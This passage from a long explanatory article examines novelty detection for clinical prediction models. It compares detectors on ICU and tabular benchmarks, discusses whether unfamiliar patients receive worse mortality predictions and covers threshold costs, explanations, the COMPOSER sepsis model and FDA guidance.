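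Each curve depends on one input, so a single KAN of this kind would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Canevaro and colleagues therefore split the training data into clusters and train one KAN on each. A patient counts as familiar if the values match the training data of any cluster. On small photographs, increasing the number of clusters from one to ten raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.94, so the combinations evidently contained most of the information.

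In tests on eICU, the detector took the hidden layers of a transformer as input. On ethnicity, its AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.585 for the Mahalanobis distance, but the difference was not statistically significant. On age, it scored 0.505. In the feature-scaling test, it averaged 0.791 over the three scaling factors, clearly above the 0.756 of the best competing post-hoc method.

The KAN paper's tables for patient records compare the KAN only with other post-hoc detectors. The figures for those detectors match the ones in the 2023 preprint, so the preprint's autoencoder results should be roughly comparable. The KAN did better than the autoencoder on ethnicity (0.614 compared with 0.551), but only about as well as the flow (0.611). On scaled features, the autoencoder's average of 0.863 was well above the KAN's. The KAN improved on other scores computed from a transformer, but the near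 groups remained almost as hard to detect.

### What thousands of other tables add

Two intensive-care databases are a narrow basis for ranking detectors. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 tables from many fields. In 790 tables, the anomalies were real problems such as fraud or equipment failure. Another 856 came mostly from classification data, with the largest class treated as familiar, and the last 800 were artificial. Each detector was trained only on familiar examples, as it would be in a hospital.

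The comparison includes neither a plain autoencoder nor a normalizing flow, so it doesn't directly show where they rank. The method most similar to an autoencoder is NPT-AD, a transformer that hides some of a record's values and tries to rebuild them. It had the worst average rank, 11.44 out of 14. The best were OutFormer (4.84), a foundation model trained in advance to detect outliers, and EGMM (4.88), an ensemble of models that each describe the data as a mixture of normal distributions. LOF had an average rank of 6.20 and nearest neighbours 6.68. These ranks are based on the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common anomalies are.

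NPT-AD's result is weak evidence against reconstruction in general. Ding and colleagues averaged each deep method's results over at most five randomly chosen settings, and they used few masking patterns for NPT-AD because their computing power was limited. TabPFN-OD, which is based on a similar idea, came third in the same comparison, with an average rank of 5.22. It uses TabPFN to predict each feature from the others and averages the errors.

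On the artificial tables, TabPFN-OD, which predicts features from one another, did better on outliers that broke the usual relationships between features (average rank 1.57) than on outliers that were just more widely spread in some features (8.40). An autoencoder's reconstruction error is similarly biased towards detecting broken relationships.

The successful EGMM ensemble averages its members' estimates of how likely a record is, so it doesn't rely on disagreement between them. Averaging the errors of ten autoencoders helped in Yong and Brintrup's experiments for the same reason.

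The ranking warrants some caution because several of the benchmark's creators also developed OutFormer, and some of the artificial outliers resemble those in OutFormer's training data. But OutFormer still ranked first on the real anomalies alone. The results also cast doubt on ADBench, the smaller collection on which autoencoders and flows had done well. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench's outliers mostly resemble random noise spread over many features, which even simple distance measures can detect.

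The benchmark is also relevant to the gap between the two detectors in the 50-feature example. Ding and colleagues trained a random forest with labelled anomalies and found that it consistently outperformed OutFormer, which was given only familiar examples. So real tables often contain information that would identify the anomalies, but a detector without labelled anomalies can't make full use of it. The near groups in intensive care may be even harder to detect than the benchmark's anomalies, because the researchers kept only real tables on which a random forest had an AUROC of at least 0.60.

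### Does the ranking hold for medical images?

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues trained networks to outline lung nodules in chest CT scans and a type of benign tumour in brain MRI scans. They then ran 13 tests with scans from other scanners, patient populations or parts of the body, and scans with artificial faults. With thresholds set for a true-positive rate of 95%, general-purpose methods such as a five-network ensemble and MC dropout had average false-positive rates between 0.59 and 0.84, where guessing gives 0.95. Two methods designed for such scans reached 0.38 and 0.31. The team's own simple method had the best average, 0.25. It counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness, compresses the counts with PCA and measures the distance to the training scans. It made no errors at that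 threshold on several tests, perhaps because scans from different scanners differ in brightness much as hospitals differ in how often they record blood pressure. Vasiliuk and colleagues left out autoencoders because earlier comparisons on medical images had found them far behind networks trained to spot artificial anomalies. Leibig and colleagues got a different result on retinal photographs, but their autoencoder rebuilt a classifier's hidden values, not the image.

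## Does an unfamiliar patient get a worse prediction?

An unfamiliar patient sometimes gets a worse prediction. Models trained on adults ranked newborns by risk of death worse than guessing, but models trained on either MIMIC-III or eICU ranked the other database's patients about as well as their own. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged both groups, which would have prevented harm to the newborns but also discarded usable predictions for patients from the other database.

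### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A hospital may want to recognise unfamiliar patients or predictions it shouldn't trust. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the real aim is to catch wrong predictions and that novelty is only a stand-in for it. They brightened familiar photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. These figures don't show how bright a photograph must be to count as out-of-domain.

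They knew which images were foreign, so they could also simulate a perfect novelty detector. When the foreign images showed new kinds of object, which the classifier couldn't label correctly, the detector still missed over 7% of all errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the foreign images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

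The problem gets worse if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a classifier gets all of these wrong, along with 6% of the familiar ones. It makes 100 errors on unfamiliar cases and 594 on familiar ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch only 14% of its errors.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how well the same detectors met both aims, using 56 versions of an image classifier. The table gives AUROCs for three of the 21 detectors they tested. GRAM uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers.

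| Score | Misclassified vs. correctly classified familiar images | Foreign vs. correctly classified familiar images | Foreign vs. misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM detected foreign images very well but was no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. Confidence was the best of the three at finding mistakes, and for the same reason it often confused foreign images with familiar ones that were hard to classify. Ranking detectors by how well they detect novelty is therefore a poor way to tell which would catch the most mistakes.

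It is hard to call a risk model's prediction for a single patient wrong. If a patient dies after the model predicted a 3% risk of death, the prediction may still have been right. Researchers can judge the predicted risks only for a group of patients, by how well the model ranks them by risk (AUROC) and whether the predicted risks match the observed death rate (calibration).

### Discarding the doubtful predictions

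When Meijerink and colleagues used class weighting and discarded the in-domain patients with the highest ensemble entropy, the AUROC for predicting death rose. Discarding those with the highest VAE error lowered it slightly, probably because extremely sick patients have unusual records but their deaths are easy to predict.

A small example shows how losing such patients lowers the AUROC. Suppose 100 patients died. Forty of them were so ill that the model ranked them above every survivor, and it ranked each of the other 60 above 75% of survivors. The AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. If a detector now removes only 20 of the extremely ill patients, the AUROC among the rest is (20 × 1 + 60 × 0.75) / 80, or about 0.81. The AUROC fell even though no prediction changed, because the detector removed patients whom the model had ranked perfectly.

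A rise in AUROC can also mislead, because it can occur even when the discarded predictions were as accurate as the rest. Suppose a model correctly assigns risks of 5%, 50% and 95% to three groups of 1,000 patients. The AUROC is 0.90. Discarding the middle group, which has the highest entropy, raises it to 0.95. Part of the improvement from using entropy in the hospital data probably arose this way. Meijerink and colleagues take the ensembles' larger gain as a sign that they also captured some epistemic uncertainty.

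Calibration would have been a more direct test of whether the predicted risks for the discarded patients were wrong. The calibration error fell as the researchers discarded patients with high entropy, but it was already so small that they drew no conclusion from the decrease.

They repeated the experiment on 10,000 bank customers, predicting who would leave the bank. Removing customers by VAE error left the AUROC about the same, so the model seems to have ranked unusual customers as well as typical ones. Unusual records did not get worse predictions in either dataset.

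### The defence of ensembles

All of those patients came from the usual population. Meijerink and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted deaths in each withheld group, which gave them an argument for ensembles. They reason that confident predictions arguably don't matter if a model generalises well to a new group, and that a warning is needed only if it generalises badly.

Their ensembles roughly fitted this description. A model trained without emergency admissions ranked them relatively poorly and had high entropy for them, whereas a model trained without elective admissions ranked those very well and had low entropy. Most of the other groups seemed to follow the same pattern. Meijerink and colleagues conclude that ensembles tend to be less certain about groups on which the model generalises badly, and call this "likely the most important aspect."

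The pattern may not come from unfamiliarity, though. Entropy follows predicted risk, and patients whose outcomes are hard to predict will have a lower AUROC even under a perfect model trained on many similar patients. To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the ordinary difficulty of the group, one would have to compare two models on the same emergency patients, one trained with such patients and one without.

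Ulmer and colleagues provide the main counterexample. Their models failed to recognise emergency admissions in the Boston data as unfamiliar, yet the AUROCs for predicting death in this group were only 0.71 to 0.75, and lower still for Bayes-by-Backprop. A hospital in this position would get poor predictions without warning, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that staff would notice only after treating several such patients.

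The ensembles did fail here, but this is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity caused the poor predictions. With emergency patients withheld, the Boston model had few deaths to learn from, so it would probably have predicted poorly for any patient. The table gives a single recalibrated network's AUROC for death in nine withheld groups. The last row shows the result for ordinary test patients when no group was withheld.

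| Withheld group | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admission | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Elective admission | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| White | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Black | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Male | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Acute renal failure | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Hypertension with complications | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Thyroid disorders | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Newborns | 0.34 | – |
| *No group withheld* | *0.847* | *0.844* |

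Withholding emergency admissions hardly shrinks the eICU training set, and the AUROC for those patients was 0.82. This fits the explanation that the Boston model had too little data, although the emergency label covers different patients in eICU.

For most adult groups, the network performed about as well as it did for patients in general. A model trained only on women had an AUROC of 0.85 for men in the Boston data, even though excluding men removed more than half of the stays from the training data. Failing to flag these men therefore did little harm to the ranking of patients. AUROCs were lower for patients with acute renal failure in both databases, but their outcomes may be harder to predict regardless of which patients a model has trained on.

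Newborns are the clearest case of an unfamiliar group with bad predictions, since the model usually gave those who died lower risks than those who survived. This may be because a healthy newborn's fast heartbeat and breathing would be alarming in an adult, while a slowing heart looks reassuring by adult standards. The novelty detectors were also best at identifying newborns as unfamiliar, so they would have helped here.

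The table doesn't show whether the predicted risks are the right size, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model doubled every patient's real risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 3% risk would be given a risk of 6%. Elective patients in Boston die less than a quarter as often as emergency patients, so a model trained without elective patients could overestimate their risk even though it ranks them very well, with an AUROC of 0.88.

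### Good predictions for foreign patients

The strongest evidence against treating novelty as a warning comes from testing models on patients from other hospitals. Ulmer and colleagues trained a deep ensemble to predict death on either MIMIC-III or eICU, then tested it on the other dataset. The AUROC was 0.87 in both directions, even though the two patient groups hardly overlap and a perfect novelty detector would have flagged all the test patients.

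The figure is suspiciously high, because ensembles trained and tested on the same database had an AUROC of only 0.847. Models trained on the other database apparently outperformed the local ones on both databases. The gap was larger for the anchored ensemble, whose AUROC on eICU was 0.832 after training there and 0.88 after training on the Boston data. More training data could explain an advantage in one direction but not in both, so the same-database and cross-database tests may have used patients who weren't equally hard to predict. The result is good evidence that the predictions remained useful, but it doesn't show that moving a model to another database leaves its performance unharmed.

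Later studies found a cost, which varied a great deal:

- *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for models trained on MIMIC-IV and applied to eICU.
- *ICare-DT* (2026) went the other way, from eICU to MIMIC-III. Early versions of its model had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.81, in some cases with only six hours of data per patient.
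- In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, models trained at another hospital lost between 0.065 and 0.115 when applied to MIMIC-IV. Logistic regression lost the least and a neural network the most.
- *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) found a loss of 0.21 when a model that predicts acute kidney injury moved from Amsterdam's database to eICU.

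The last of these studies also found that models trained on MIMIC or eICU transferred better than others, especially from one of these databases to the other. Ulmer and colleagues used this pair, so theirs is a favourable case. It's also the pair researchers use most. According to *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review, only 84 of 572 studies tested their model on data from another source, and 67 of those 84 used MIMIC. At a hospital in another country, flagged patients may get worse predictions than the American results suggest.

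The 2026 study of observation patterns helps explain how patients can look so unfamiliar and still get good predictions. It tested whether a model benefits from knowing when staff take measurements, as well as the measurements themselves. This timing information improved predictions within MIMIC-IV, but in eICU it lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.819 to 0.818. So relying on charting habits, which may be what makes the hospitals easy to tell apart, did almost no harm on average. The effect varied between hospitals. The timing information helped in 57% of the larger ones and presumably did nothing or some harm in the rest.

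Calibration can also change separately from ranking. When *ICare-DT* retrained its eICU models on growing shares of the MIMIC-III data, the ranking of patients improved but the calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.078. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a transfer judged by AUROC alone could seem successful even if the predicted risks had become less accurate.

### New people or new outcomes?

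Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, distinguish new entities from unknown classes, two kinds of novelty that most tests of detectors mix together. In an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories, for example, each seller is an entity and each category is a class. They want a detector to accept a listing from a new seller in a known category but flag a listing in an unknown category.

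In a mortality model, patients or hospitals are the entities, and death and survival are the classes. A withheld patient group consists of new entities with known classes, so by this standard a good detector should accept it. The tests in the earlier sections instead reward a detector for flagging such a group. Neither standard is simply right, but a detector could pass one test and fail the other.

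Wu and colleagues studied tabular foundation models, mainly version 2 of TabPFN. Tests usually split a dataset at random, so the familiar test cases belong to people or sellers who also appear in the table of past cases given to the model. The researchers replaced these test cases with ones from new people or sellers and kept the unknown classes the same. On six tasks, this lowered the AUROC of all eight detectors by 5.2 to 15.8 points out of 100. Ordinary tests had evidently overestimated the detectors because they included no familiar cases from new people or sellers.

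The hand gesture table shows the problem most clearly. TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar entities, 0.76 for an unknown gesture and 0.51 for known gestures from new entities. Using low confidence as a warning would have flagged the new entities before the unknown gesture.

Distance from the training data detected the unknown gesture much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.177, but it also flagged new entities. The detector that Wu and colleagues propose, also called CCD, removes one group of entities at a time from the table, scores them as if they were new, and compares new cases' distances with theirs. Suppose patients from familiar hospitals usually lie 3 units from their nearest neighbours, and patients from a removed hospital usually lie 8 units away. CCD would treat a patient from a new hospital who also lies 8 units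 away as ordinary, because that distance is typical of removed patients, even though it is unusual for familiar ones. CCD combines three such distances with TabPFN's confidence, which gets more weight if it stays above 0.9 for many of the removed cases.

CCD's AUROC averaged 0.818 across 14 tables. The average was 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to ignore new entities and 0.682 for OutFormer, which did best in the large comparison of outlier detectors.

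At least three of the tables concern health or biology: cardiotocography (recordings of a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions), dementia and mice. The problem was severe on the mice and dementia tables. TabPFN's confidence score did 38 points worse on the mice table after the switch to new entities, and it did far worse than guessing on the dementia table.

None of the tables the paper names contains intensive-care records. Its selection rules also exclude mortality prediction, because they require at least three classes, one of which serves as the unknown, and mortality has only two, death and survival.

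The distinction also fails for newborns. They are new entities with known outcomes, so by this standard a detector should accept them, but the predictions for them were worse than guessing. Even when the outcomes are familiar, a patient's readings may relate to them in an unfamiliar way.

Newer models may lose less accuracy on new entities. *Beyond IID* (2026), which supplied six of the tasks, found that tree-based and conventional deep learning models still predicted best when the test cases came from new groups. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results as good as the best of these on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Better predictions for new groups would make flagging them less urgent, but they don't show that we can use the model's confidence to distinguish a new person from a new kind of case.

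### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Guérin and colleagues object to detecting novelty as a goal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts the goal but argues that existing detectors can't achieve it, and not only because they confuse label uncertainty with novelty.

A classifier's hidden layer may discard the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same hidden values as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Even when the hidden layer contains useful information, a detector has no way to identify the useful features. On a large image dataset, using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar dataset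 made detection worse on others.

An autoencoder avoids the first difficulty because it uses the whole record. The paper has a separate argument against detectors that model the data. If *p*(*x*) describes familiar patients and *q*(*x*) describes the new population, the odds that a patient is out-of-domain are proportional to

*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

A density-based detector estimates only *p*(*x*), and its scores depend on the scale used to record the data. If a hospital records a laboratory value *x* as its logarithm, the density at each patient is multiplied by *x*, so two patients who had equal scores may now have different ones. The ratio does not change with the scale.

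The paper illustrates this with a single reading that averages 0 in familiar patients and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A correct model of the familiar patients is centred at 0, and using its density as the novelty score gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below all the patients describes the data worse but detects unfamiliar patients better, with an AUROC of 0.92, because its score ranks patients from the lowest reading to the highest.

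The absurd model scores better in this example only because the unfamiliar readings happen to be higher. If they averaged −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. As in the example with 50 features, someone who doesn't know the direction of the shift has good reason to prefer the detector that works in both directions.

Some poor results also come from mistakes in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces the failure of detectors on one benchmark to a class that was counted as out-of-domain even though the model had trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still supports the wider argument, because it also reports a gap between ordinary detectors and those with access to out-of-domain data.

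The argument is strongest for new classes, such as dogs shown to a network trained only on cats, but new classes rarely arise in mortality prediction. For milder shifts, such as images from a different hospital, the "wrong questions" paper argues that it is often better for a model to generalise to the new inputs than to flag them. It warns that these two goals can conflict. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of out-of-domain images improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

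The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a definition that would suit hospitals better. It counts an input as out-of-distribution if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. By that definition, newborns are out-of-domain for a model trained on adults, while many eICU patients are in-domain for one trained on Boston patients. An autoencoder can't apply this definition, because both groups have unfamiliar records and only their outcomes show which group the model predicts well.

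## How would a hospital choose a detector and act on its flags?

A hospital can't choose a detector from a published ranking, because the best detector on one set of records was sometimes worse than guessing on another. The hospital has to test detectors on its own patients and decide how many false alarms staff can handle and what a doctor or nurse should do about a flag. The developers of one working system found that last question unclear.

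### Testing candidates on local patients

Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend testing a detector on three kinds of patients. The first kind fail a fixed entry criterion, such as age. The second fail a criterion that can change during their stay, such as being on a ventilator. The third have a new or rare disease, and the hospital may have to withhold their records from the training data.

Unlike the other groups, the changeable criteria test whether a detector that runs every day stops flagging patients as they recover, as it should. For the readmission model, the same patient can be out-of-domain on Monday and in-domain on Thursday, once they are about to leave intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues examined this kind of change by scoring ventilated patients on their first, middle and last days on the ventilator.

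They leave open how to combine the results of several tests into one choice of detector. A plain average gives every group equal weight, although failing to flag a group does little harm if the risk model predicts well for it. Giving more weight to groups with poor predictions would make sense if the hospital has enough outcome data to identify them.

The hospital should also check whether the detector flags patients with the rarer outcome much more often than other patients. Suppose 130 of 1,000 in-domain patients died, and a detector flags 50 of the 1,000, including 30 who died. It flags only 5% of patients overall, but 23% of those who died and 2.3% of the survivors. If a flag hides the prediction, the hospital loses nearly a quarter of the predictions for the patients it most needs to identify.

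The choice also depends on the number of features and training patients. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that kernel density estimators, which estimate density by averaging over nearby training patients, get much worse as the number of features grows. Autoencoders and PPCA are less affected because they compress the features. LOF needs a lot of time and memory when there are many training patients, because it searches them for neighbours.

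### What a flag can tell the staff

A warning that a patient is unusual gives staff little to act on, so a detector should also show which features raised the score. An autoencoder's error on each feature shows this directly. For other detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using the SHAP tool to calculate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature's real value is added to different combinations of the other features. The values for all features add up to the difference between the patient's score and an average score.

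Calculating Shapley values takes many runs of the detector, which can be slow:

| Detector | Seconds to score one patient | Seconds to explain one score with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.0006 | 1.8 |
| PPCA | 0.0016 | 1.8 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.078 | 24 |
| VAE | 0.137 | 34 |
| DUE | 0.029 | 46 |
| LOF | 0.004 | 68 |

Speed is a weak reason to reject a detector that works better. All the detectors score patients fast enough. Explaining the scores of 1,000 patients one after another would take about half an hour with the autoencoder and 19 hours with LOF, but a hospital needs explanations only for flagged patients. A 24-second wait for the flow's explanation seems acceptable.

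Zadorozhny and colleagues propose two ways to check the explanations. In the first, researchers split patients by a single feature, train the detector on one group and score the other. That feature should then rank highly in the explanations. In the second, clinicians look at the test patients with the highest scores and compare their most influential readings with typical values. This comparison can also reveal patients who should never have been in the training population.

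Correlated features make explanations harder to read because a high score is split among them. In the Boston data, each clinical variable produced 42 features, so an unusual blood pressure could appear as dozens of small contributions. A nurse would probably find one total for each clinical variable more useful than a list of separate statistics.

### Catching impossible values first

A hospital should remove impossible readings before running any detector. Meijerink and colleagues suggest handling abnormal values during data preparation, since an ensemble can't be expected to flag them and may make a very confident prediction from a corrupted record.

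A range check is also easier to act on than a novelty score. It can flag a temperature of 370 °C as impossible, and a nurse can correct it to 37.0. The check should run on the raw readings, because once the software has calculated its statistics, that one typing error has changed the maximum, mean, standard deviation and skew over several overlapping periods, and the cause is harder to find.

The limits should exclude only impossible values. A body temperature of 25 °C can occur in severe hypothermia, so a check based on normal ranges would discard the sickest patients. Simple rules can also cover pairs of readings. For example, mean arterial pressure can't be lower than diastolic pressure or higher than systolic pressure.

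Faults that affect every patient at once are easiest to see in a summary of all patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that tracks the median of every input and compares it with limits taken from the training data. Such a dashboard would immediately show that all blood pressures had switched to kilopascals, which an autoencoder might miss.

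### What a threshold costs

To set a threshold, the hospital scores in-domain patients held out from training and decides what share of them it is willing to flag. If it accepts 5%, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. An autoencoder usually reconstructs training patients better than new ones, so a threshold based on training patients would be too low and cause more false alarms than planned.

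This procedure needs no data from out-of-domain patients, but it controls only the false alarm rate. The share of out-of-domain patients the detector catches will depend on which ones the hospital sees, and the test groups are only examples of those it might see.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are out-of-domain, and a detector flags 80% of them and 20% of the other 980. It correctly flags 16 patients and wrongly flags 196, so only 7.5% of its 212 flags are correct.

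A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar patients. The table assumes that novelty scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, in which case this detector has an AUROC of 0.88.

| Familiar patients flagged | Unfamiliar patients found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
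| 1% | 5 | 10 | about a third |

At the strictest threshold, the detector misses three-quarters of the unfamiliar patients, and most of its flags are still wrong. False flags outnumber correct ones mainly because unfamiliar patients are rare. If a new disease made 200 of the 1,000 patients unfamiliar, the original threshold would produce 160 correct flags and 160 false ones.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag does. If it hides the prediction, 196 familiar patients lose a usable risk estimate. If it only adds a note, it takes up staff attention, which is often already stretched. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that the second version of Epic's widely used sepsis model had a high alert burden and that a low share of its alerts were correct.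 Its AUROC for predicting sepsis was still between 0.82 and 0.92. A novelty detector's flags on such a ward would add to many other warnings.

A detector that is too weak to flag individual patients reliably can still help a hospital notice a change in its patient population. With an AUROC of 0.55 and a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients, it would flag only about 7% of unfamiliar ones. But if all 1,000 of next month's patients were unfamiliar, the hospital would get about 71 flags instead of the usual 50. Chance normally moves that count by about seven, so a rise of 21 would be a good reason to investigate.

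### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, is one of the few systems used on hospital patients that have a built-in test for unfamiliar inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. They developed and tested it with records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive-care units in two US health systems.

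Every hour, COMPOSER compresses a patient's data into a short list of numbers, *h*. Before it predicts a risk, it compares *h* with two reference sets from the training data, one of hours from patients with sepsis and one of hours from patients without it. The strangeness of *h* relative to a set is

*η* = −[cos(*h*, *h*₁) + … + cos(*h*, *h*_M)]

where *h*₁ to *h*_M are the examples in the set. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. COMPOSER then calculates what share of the set's own examples are at least as strange. Statisticians call this share a p-value, and the general method is conformal prediction.

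Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 120 of the non-sepsis examples are at least as strange as the new hour, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.12. COMPOSER predicts a risk because at least one p-value exceeds 0.05. If the second count were 40, both p-values would be below 0.05, and COMPOSER would return "indeterminate".

If a familiar hour were a random draw from one of these reference sets, COMPOSER should reject it no more than about 5% of the time. But it rejected roughly 20% of the hours from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. A likely reason is that Shashikumar and colleagues didn't choose the reference sets at random. They selected examples according to how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, using a criterion that penalised missed sepsis more than false alarms. The test therefore accepts hours like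 those the model handled well, which is closer to what a hospital wants than a test of novelty alone. However, this selection also means that a hospital can't use the 0.05 cut-off to predict how many patients the model will reject.

The lower rejection rate for sepsis is reassuring because sepsis is the rarer outcome, which a detector could easily reject too often. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour rejected.

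The cosine uses only the direction of *h*, so multiplying every number in *h* by 100 doesn't change the result. An extreme record could therefore pass the test if its compressed numbers were very large but in familiar proportions. An autoencoder can have a similar problem, because it can perfectly rebuild a record far from any patient.

In the second health system's intensive-care units, COMPOSER had 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. Two things weaken this result as evidence for the rejection test. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving older measurements less weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the test. And the share of alarms that were correct was almost the same, at 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with a large drop in false alarms at similar sensitivity.

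### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

The hospital evaluation by Boussina and colleagues covered 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. Of these, 5,065 arrived in the 705 days before COMPOSER went live in December 2022, and 1,152 in the 145 days after. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, and nurses answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

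After the launch, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends that accounted for age, illness severity, season and other factors had predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 deaths avoided. Patients also received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments 53.4% of the time, compared with an expected 48.4%.

More than half of the estimated drop in deaths depends on the statistical model. Observed mortality fell only 0.8 points from 10.3% before the launch, and the rest of the estimated drop comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction may be right, since the months after the launch included a whole winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the researchers had less than two years of earlier data for estimating the seasonal effect, some of it from the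 COVID-19 pandemic. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

The study was not randomised and had no comparison department working without COMPOSER during the same months. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say that they did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the benefit can't all be attributed to the rejection test, because the study compared care before and after a whole programme that included the risk model, alerts, staff training and regular feedback to nurses. Greater awareness of sepsis could also have helped. Measuring the value of the rejection test would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that always makes a prediction. The title of a commentary on the study, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems: more than just the algorithm*,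 makes a similar point.

The preparation for COMPOSER's launch is worth copying regardless of the outcome. Doctors first reviewed its output in real time without showing alerts to the nurses, and the team adjusted the system in response. A hospital could test a novelty detector the same way, by counting its flags and having clinicians judge them before anyone relies on them.

### Unfamiliar records and doubtful outcomes

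Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that each group can have a specific action. For example, if too much data is missing, the software could recommend more laboratory tests.

A hospital that runs both an ensemble and a novelty detector can similarly use the ensemble's predictive entropy to find uncertain outcomes and the detector to find unfamiliar records. The table gives one possible set of responses.

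| | Ensemble confident | Ensemble doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar record** | Show the prediction. | Show the risk and leave the decision to the doctor. |
| **Unfamiliar record** | Check the data and warn that the model may be extrapolating. | Check the data and withhold the prediction. |

The bottom-left case is the main reason to add a novelty detector, because with an ensemble alone, that prediction would look reliable. However, using both tools means flagging more familiar patients. If each tool flags 5% of them and the two are independent, almost 10% get at least one flag. Meijerink and colleagues also point out that a separate detector is another model to explain to users, and it may be as opaque as the first.

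*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a newer system from the COMPOSER team that separates the two kinds of doubt. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar records, which is the detector's job in the table. When a record passes but its risk score falls in a range where alerts are seldom right, a language model does the job the table gives to the doctor. It evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it.

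### What regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses unfamiliar inputs mainly through labelling and monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA's non-binding draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends that labels describe the training data, the inputs a model needs and all its known limitations. It gives the example of a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor who knows this can be more cautious when the model suggests that diagnosis.

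A label works well for limits a doctor can see, such as a minimum age, but it can't help them recognise an unusual combination of 588 features.

FDA also recommends testing whether a model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs. For models already in use, it suggests that monitoring plans cover changes in the patient population, shifts in input data, and corruption such as missing values or duplicate records, though it notes that such changes do not always raise concerns about harm to patients. Its advice on cyberattacks includes strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns, similar to the range checks described above. None of these recommendations includes a novelty score for each patient. The guidance was still a draft when FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its publishing plans.

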